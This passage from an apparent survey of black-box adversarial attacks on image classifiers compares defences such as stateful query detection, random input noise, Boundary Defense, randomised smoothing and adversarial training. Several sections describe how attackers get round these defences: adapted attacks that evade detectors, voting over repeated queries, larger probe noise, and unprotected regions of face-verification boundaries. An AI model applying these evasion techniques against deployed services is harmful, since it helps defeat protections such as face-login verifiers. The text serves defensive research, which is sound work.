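The last row matters most for face recognition. A camera login may send several frames of the same person within a second, and the same person may log in every day. A detector that rejects a fifth of such images would be hard to use without changes. Each image is submitted for a known account, so a verifier could use a separate threshold for repeated images of the same person, but none of these tests included that.

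Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use a second phase of detection to try to separate attacks from harmless repetition. The first phase collects similar queries, using a fingerprint much like Blacklight's. Once it has collected 15, the second phase takes the classifier's score for the label of the first image on each query and tests whether it depends on earlier scores. An attacker chooses queries based on previous answers, so the scores tend to drift, while Lee and colleagues expect the scores of camera stills to vary independently. The service can run this test even if it shows users only labels, because it has the scores.

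The tests covered five attacks, including the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJumpAttack, with the first 50 queries of each hidden among ordinary photographs and camera stills. The detector flagged 98% to 100% of the attack queries, after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. On ImageNet, 6% of the queries it flagged were legitimate, compared with 42% for Blacklight. It used at most about 25 megabytes of memory.

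In a second test, each detector received 100 series of each kind, with 50 queries per series. Lee and colleagues' detector caught all 100 attacks and flagged none of the honest series. Blacklight also caught every attack, but flagged at least 96 of the 100 series of camera stills. After the researchers tuned Blacklight for overall accuracy, it flagged none of the honest series but caught only 53 of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

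One kind of benign query stream consisted of copies of a single picture, each with fresh random noise. GeoDA's probes around a boundary point are much the same, apart from the strength of the noise. The second phase would therefore probably have to recognise GeoDA by its searches or by the shift from one boundary point to the next. These signs may be enough, since HopSkipJumpAttack works in a similar way and was always caught, but nobody has tested the defence on GeoDA.

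Lee and colleagues describe an earlier method that flags accounts sending many images whose two highest class scores are nearly equal. They object that it may raise the alarm only when the attacker is already close to success. This objection is weaker for GeoDA and HopSkipJumpAttack, because their first binary search reaches the boundary while the image is still badly distorted.

### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

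Loosening a detector's threshold makes it catch more attack queries but also flag more legitimate ones. Hooda and colleagues tried to work out how good this trade-off can be.

In their simplest model, the detector rounds every value of an image and raises an alarm if the result exactly matches an earlier query. Let E be the chance that an attacker's noise moves at least one value across a rounding edge, starting from the middle of each interval. The share of attack queries detected then satisfies

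detection rate ≤ 1 − E·(1 − false-alarm rate)

If E is 0.9, a detector with no false alarms catches at most 10% of the attack queries, and one that catches half of them has a false-alarm rate of at least 44%.

For D values and noise with standard deviation β, measured in rounding intervals,

E = 1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^D

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The paper instead prints (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^D, the chance that every value crosses an edge. For an image with thousands of values, that chance is practically zero, so the printed bound would allow perfect detection at any false-alarm rate.

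A second theorem covers detectors that measure distances between features of the images. If M is the average distance between two honest images, the detection rate is at most the probability that the attacker's noise is shorter than

(K_U/K_L) · M / (1 − false-alarm rate)

K_U and K_L are the largest and smallest factors by which the features can stretch a distance. Because K_U is at least K_L, this length is at least M. The theorem therefore limits detection only if the noise is about as long as the distance between two unrelated photographs. The noise in these attacks is far shorter, so the theorem doesn't rule out a nearly perfect detector.

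The better evidence comes from their experiments with the features that Blacklight and PIHA use, on up to a million images per test. When attack queries were noisier, the detectors had to accept more false alarms for the same detection rate. But too much noise also makes the attacker's estimate of the normal to the decision boundary inaccurate.

How many false alarms a service can accept depends on what it does after one. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a service with a million honest queries a day would raise about 1,000 false alarms. If it closed an account after each alarm, a user who sent 1,000 pictures would have a 63% chance of losing the account, assuming false alarms are independent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice. With Blacklight, an honest user who triggers a false alarm loses only the answer to that query.

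### Adapted attacks and the defenders' reply

Attacks adapted to detectors such as Blacklight and PIHA have evaded them. Chen and colleagues argue that a detector is still useful if it makes attacks expensive, and the adapted versions of NES they tried still raised at least 100 alarms on average.

Newer detectors look for something other than similarity, or make the similarity check harder to predict. Park and colleagues tested GWAD against four adapted attacks from one family. These attacks succeeded 75% to 98% of the time against Blacklight and 71% to 100% against PIHA, but at most 5% against GWAD. Lee and colleagues add randomness to the rounding step of their fingerprint. Two attacks from the same family, allowed up to 50,000 queries per image, failed against it on all 20 images from each of two datasets, though they say this doesn't rule out a successful attack.

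Both results come from the detectors' designers. In 2020, Blacklight also did well against most of the countermeasures its designers tried.

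## Defences that alter the answers or the boundary

Instead of looking for attacks, a service can make its answers less useful to an attacker, or train its network so that the decision boundary lies further from real images.

### Disguising the scores

Some defences change only the scores. AAA (2022) shifts them so that a score-based attacker follows the wrong slope. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits, the raw scores from which the probabilities are computed, by a random factor. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) computes the change to the probabilities that best turns the measured slope away from the true one. All three are designed to keep the same class on top.

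If the defence leaves every image's top class the same, the service returns the same labels as before, and a label-only attack takes the same steps. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) tested AAA against SignFlip, a label-only attack that flips the signs of randomly chosen entries in the change to the image. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50's accuracy under attack was 20.5% without AAA and 20.4% with it, while VGG19's was 6.4% without it and 5.7% with it.

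An attacker facing such a defence may do better by ignoring the scores. Javeri and colleagues ran Square Attack, a score-based method that changes random squares of the image, on ResNet-50 with 1,000 queries and an l-infinity limit of 0.05. It succeeded on 99.5% of images without a defence and on 47.1% with AAA. DPAttack, which uses only labels, succeeded on 97.5% against undefended ResNet-50 with the same query and l-infinity limits, and AAA should leave that figure almost unchanged.

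### Noise that changes labels

Random noise can change the labels too. Qin, Fan and colleagues (*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, 2021) add fresh Gaussian noise to every submitted image. Byun, Go and Kim (*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, 2021) do the same with weaker noise, which takes one line of code.

Most ordinary photographs lie far enough from the decision boundary that weak noise doesn't change their labels, but an attacker's queries often lie closer. On CIFAR-10, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per value changed the label of 2% of unaltered images, compared with 39% of GeoDA's queries, 23% of the Boundary Attack's, 22% of Sign-OPT's and 19% of HopSkipJumpAttack's.

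Noise can make a binary search settle on the wrong point. In the earlier example, the two images were 40 apart and the label changed at position 0.3, which is 12 from the original. Suppose the boundary is flat and its shortest distance from the original is 0.2. The query at position 0.28125 is then 0.75 short of the crossing along the segment, but only 0.0125 from the boundary. With noise of 0.01, it returns the wrong label about 11% of the time. The search then discards the part of the segment that contains the crossing, and the attacker gets a supposed boundary point that the classifier usually labels correctly.

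Byun and colleagues did not test SurFree, but it may be vulnerable in a similar way, because it accepts a new image after a single wrong label. If noise caused that label, the attack continues from a correctly classified image and looks only for points even closer to the original.

### How many more queries the estimate needs

The estimate of the normal averages many labels, so it can tolerate some errors. Suppose each label flips with probability q, whatever the probe. A share q of the probes then counts with the wrong sign, which reduces the average's component along the normal to 1 − 2q of its former length. The sideways error stays the same. To restore the original accuracy, the attacker has to multiply the number of probes by

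1 / (1 − 2q)²

This is 1.6 times as many at q = 0.1, 4 times at q = 0.25 and 25 times at q = 0.4.

Input noise does less damage than this formula suggests, because it mostly flips the labels of probes that lie very close to the boundary, and these contribute little to the average. Let σ be the standard deviation of the attacker's noise and ν that of the defender's. For a flat boundary through the boundary point, the share of flipped labels is arctan(ν/σ)/π, and the number of probes grows by a factor of

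1 + (ν/σ)²

A flip rate of 40% corresponds to ν/σ = 3.1, which requires about 10 times as many probes, rather than 25 times as many. Qin and colleagues found that the same ratio governs how well noise protects against score-based attacks.

The attacker can therefore respond with larger probe noise. If ν is 0.001 and σ is 0.005, the estimate needs only 4% more probes. If ν is 0.01 instead, it needs five times as many. But larger probes require the boundary to stay nearly flat over a greater distance. When Qin and colleagues raised the probe noise of score-based NES from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, the share of failed attacks rose from 5.1% to 22.8%.

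### Results with noisy inputs

Byun and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with 250 ImageNet photographs, counting an attack as successful if the l2 distortion was at most 5. The table shows success rates after 20,000 queries:

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJumpAttack | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 88.0% | 99.6% | 72.0% |
| Input noise, 0.001 | 76.1% | 8.0% | 32.4% | 9.2% |
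| Input noise, 0.01 | 75.5% | 7.2% | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Random resizing and padding | 74.3% | 13.2% | 16.0% | 15.2% |
| Adversarial training | 57.9% | 32.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Noise of 0.01 stopped most attacks and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, the researchers ran GeoDA with its original settings, which assume a classifier without noise. On CIFAR-10, noise of only 0.001 flipped 31% of GeoDA's labels, which suggests that GeoDA's own probes were about as small. The results therefore show that GeoDA fails with these settings, but not that it would fail with larger probes.

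HopSkipJumpAttack coped better with the weaker noise. On CIFAR-10, with a distortion limit of 1, it still succeeded on 81.9% of images after 10,000 queries, compared with 89.2% without noise. GeoDA's success rate fell from 76.5% to 12.2%. One likely reason is that a single bad estimate can undo GeoDA's earlier progress, but not HopSkipJumpAttack's.

Larger steps also help score-based attackers. In the 2026 tests by Javeri and colleagues, input noise of 0.01 lowered Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-50 only from 99.5% to 83.5%.

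### Voting against the noise

An attacker can also send each query several times and use the most common label. Byun and colleagues adapted HopSkipJumpAttack in this way and tested it on CIFAR-10 with input noise of 0.01. The success rates at equal total budgets were:

| Total queries | No voting | 5 copies per query | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | – | – |
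| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | – | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | – | – | 46.6% |

Voting helped only with budgets of around 100,000 queries or more, and it didn't help GeoDA, which stayed at 12.2% with ten copies per query and 100,000 queries in total.

Voting is an inefficient way to improve the estimate of the normal. When the labels are almost random, a vote over T copies of a probe strengthens the signal by a factor of about √(2T/π), while T fresh probes improve the signal-to-error ratio by a factor of √T. Voting therefore needs about 57% more queries for the same accuracy. It is more useful in a binary search, where one wrong answer can spoil the result. An attack that voted only in the binary search and used larger, unrepeated probes to estimate the normal should need fewer queries than one that repeats everything.

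### Noise inside the network

Nguyen and colleagues add the noise to a hidden layer, meaning to the values the network computes between its input and its output. Noise of a given strength affects the answer more if the classifier's margin (the right class's score minus the highest other score) is sensitive to that layer. The variance it adds to the margin is approximately

ν·‖∇_h L‖²

where ν is now the variance of the noise, L is the margin and ∇_h L is its gradient with respect to the hidden values. The researchers found that the hidden layers' sensitivity, relative to the input's, increases as an image moves towards an adversarial example. The noise should thus interfere more during an attack than in ordinary use.

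Against score-based attacks, noise in the hidden layers usually protected better than input noise. Against the label-only SignFlip, it did worse on both networks:

| Network | Defence | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under SignFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 97.7% | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Input noise | 93.5% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Hidden-layer noise | 92.1% | 82.5% |
| VGG19 | None | 96.3% | 6.4% |
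| VGG19 | Input noise | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| VGG19 | Hidden-layer noise | 93.5% | 76.5% |

Both kinds of noise lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points here. Qin and colleagues reduced this loss by briefly retraining the network on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was 96.6% accurate without noise and 93.6% accurate with noise of 0.02, while a retrained network with noise of 0.05 was 92.4% accurate.

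### Boundary Defense

*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) adds noise only to low-confidence predictions, because noise is needed mainly near the decision boundary. If the highest class probability is below a threshold θ, the method adds Gaussian noise to all the probabilities before choosing the label. With θ = 0.3 and noise of 0.1, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points, depending on the network.

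In tests of targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet images, the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack all succeeded every time without the defence. With θ = 0.1, their success rates were 0%, 14% and 34%, and with θ = 0.3 none succeeded. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack still succeeded on 7% of images with θ = 0.7.

The noise is very strong for a network with 1,000 classes. Suppose the two leading classes each have a probability of 0.2 and the rest are close to zero. The largest of 1,000 noise values is typically about 0.32, so the service returns an unrelated class roughly three times out of four. A targeted attacker then rarely sees the target label, but for an untargeted attacker every unrelated label counts as a success. An image may only have to reach a low-confidence region for the service to mislabel it most of the time.

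The defence also leaves part of the boundary unprotected. The highest probability can fall below 0.3 only if at least four classes share the total. Where only two classes are likely, both have a probability near 0.5 at the boundary, so the service adds no noise. For a face verifier that computes probabilities for yes and no, the higher one is always at least 0.5, so the threshold would have to be above 0.5 for the service to add any noise.

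Aithal and Li report that raising the query limit from 10,000 to 10 billion made no significant difference. At 1,000 queries a second, 10 billion queries would take 116 days per image, so the attacks presumably stopped long before the limit. Aithal and Li also varied the attackers' step sizes, but their main adaptive tests did not include voting or an attack that avoids the low-confidence region.

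### What counts as a successful attack

In their main comparison, Aithal and Li count any image with the target label as a success, however distorted it is. By this measure, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 100% of images against six networks from RobustBench, a collection of models trained to resist attacks, but on only 7% against Boundary Defense. A targeted attack starts from an image that already has the target label, so on a network with stable labels it succeeds before making any progress. The 100% rate therefore doesn't show that the six networks were weak.

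Mahmood and Rathbun warn against such comparisons in their survey of 20 black-box attacks. They classify published success rates by which of three conditions the attack had to meet: producing a wrong label (or the target label), staying within a query budget, and staying below a distortion limit. For example, one score-based attack has a published success rate of 100% on Inception-v3 and Square Attack has one of 92.2%, but only Square Attack had to meet a distortion limit. The GeoDA paper reports the median distortion at a fixed query budget, which doesn't show how many images met any particular limit.

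The survey's success rates for QEBA and SurFree can't be compared directly, because their distortion limits use different measures. The survey reports high success for QEBA at the "minimal distortion" of 0.001, which is a mean squared change per value. It reports 90% success within 500 queries for SurFree, at an l2 distortion limit of 30.

### Randomised smoothing

The defences so far make an attack harder without guaranteeing that it fails. Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee for individual images. The service makes many noisy copies of the submitted image, classifies each one and returns the most common label. If the leading label has a probability p above one half under noise of standard deviation σ, then no change with an l2 norm below

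R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The guarantee holds for every attack, including one by an attacker who knows the network's weights.

A flat boundary is the worst case for this formula. If noise leaves an image on the correct side with probability p, a flat boundary is exactly R away. For a boundary of any other shape with the same p, the smoothed classifier's boundary is at least R away.

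The service has to estimate p from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, it can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993. With σ = 0.25, this gives a radius of about 0.62. The median distortion that GeoDA reached on an undefended ResNet-50 was larger, at 1.01, so the certificate would not rule out a change of that size, although an attack outside the radius may still fail.

Weak noise gives almost no guarantee. With σ = 0.01, the same 1,000 copies would certify a radius of only 0.025. Byun and colleagues note that certified defences use noise of at least 0.25, which is 25 times the level they recommend. Strong noise lowers accuracy, and classifying 1,000 copies multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

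Smoothing also removes most of the randomness that makes noisy labels hard to use. Qin and colleagues object that a majority vote by the service can help an attacker estimate the gradient more accurately, since the service evaluates the model many times for each vote while the attacker uses only one query. Smoothing's protection against label-only attacks therefore has to come from where it places the boundary.

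### Adversarial training and the robustness gain

Adversarial training, or training on attacked images, moves the boundary away from real images. In their 2021 paper on this method, Rahmati and colleagues, all of whom had also worked on GeoDA, argue that it protects less well against label-only attacks than against white-box ones. They measure the protection by the robustness gain:

η = distortion needed on the adversarially trained network / distortion needed on the ordinary network

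For the white-box attack DeepFool on ResNet-50, the distortion rose from 0.209 to 3.618, a factor of about 17. The factors for the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJumpAttack and GeoDA were smaller and grew with the number of queries.

Rahmati and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to flatter boundaries, which make estimates of the normal more useful. But how flat a boundary looks from the image depends on its curvature multiplied by its distance, so if training makes the nearest boundary 17 times more distant, the curvature has to fall by more than a factor of 17 for the boundary to look flatter. DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the boundary as flat, provides some evidence that the curvature falls this much, since its median number of steps fell from four to two and its maximum from 15 to four.

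The gain grows with the number of queries, but this is weaker evidence. An untargeted attack starts from a heavily distorted image on either network, so the gain is likely to be small at first regardless of the curvature. As the attack approaches the shortest distance on both networks, the gain has to move towards the white-box value.

The comparison between attacks is more informative. The distortions that Byun and colleagues measured on an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 imply these gains:

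| Attack | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDA | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Sign-OPT | 3.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 4.7 | 7.4 | 10.5 |

GeoDA, which relies most heavily on a flat boundary, had the smallest gains. After 5,000 queries, its mean distortion was higher than HopSkipJumpAttack's on the ordinary network (6.4 against 4.4) but lower on the adversarially trained one (14.5 against 21.0). By 20,000 queries, the two attacks were nearly level on the adversarially trained network, at 12.9 and 13.5. Rahmati and colleagues likewise found that GeoDA had a clear advantage only on the adversarially trained network.

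Despite the smaller gain, every attack needed a larger change to fool the network after training. The true success rates were probably lower than the earlier table suggests, because the table seems to count images that the trained network misclassified before any attack. In another ImageNet test by Byun and colleagues, such images accounted for 26 percentage points of the success rate against this defence. If the share was the same here, the attacks themselves succeeded on only 6% to 10% of the images, close to the result with input noise of 0.01.

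Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with less than one for noise. Its advantage is that the larger distance remains even if the attacker chooses better settings for noisy labels. These networks date from 2021 or earlier, so the figures don't measure how well current robust models resist label-only attacks. In 2026, Paiton and colleagues also found flatter boundaries after adversarial training, which supports the geometric part of the argument.

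Input noise and adversarial training can work together, and combining them matters most when the attacker has substitute models. Byun and colleagues tested a score-based attack that uses gradients from two substitutes, with an l-infinity limit and 20,000 queries. Among images that the defended network classified correctly before the attack, it succeeded on 59.6% with input noise of 0.01, 55.6% with adversarial training and 16.4% with both.
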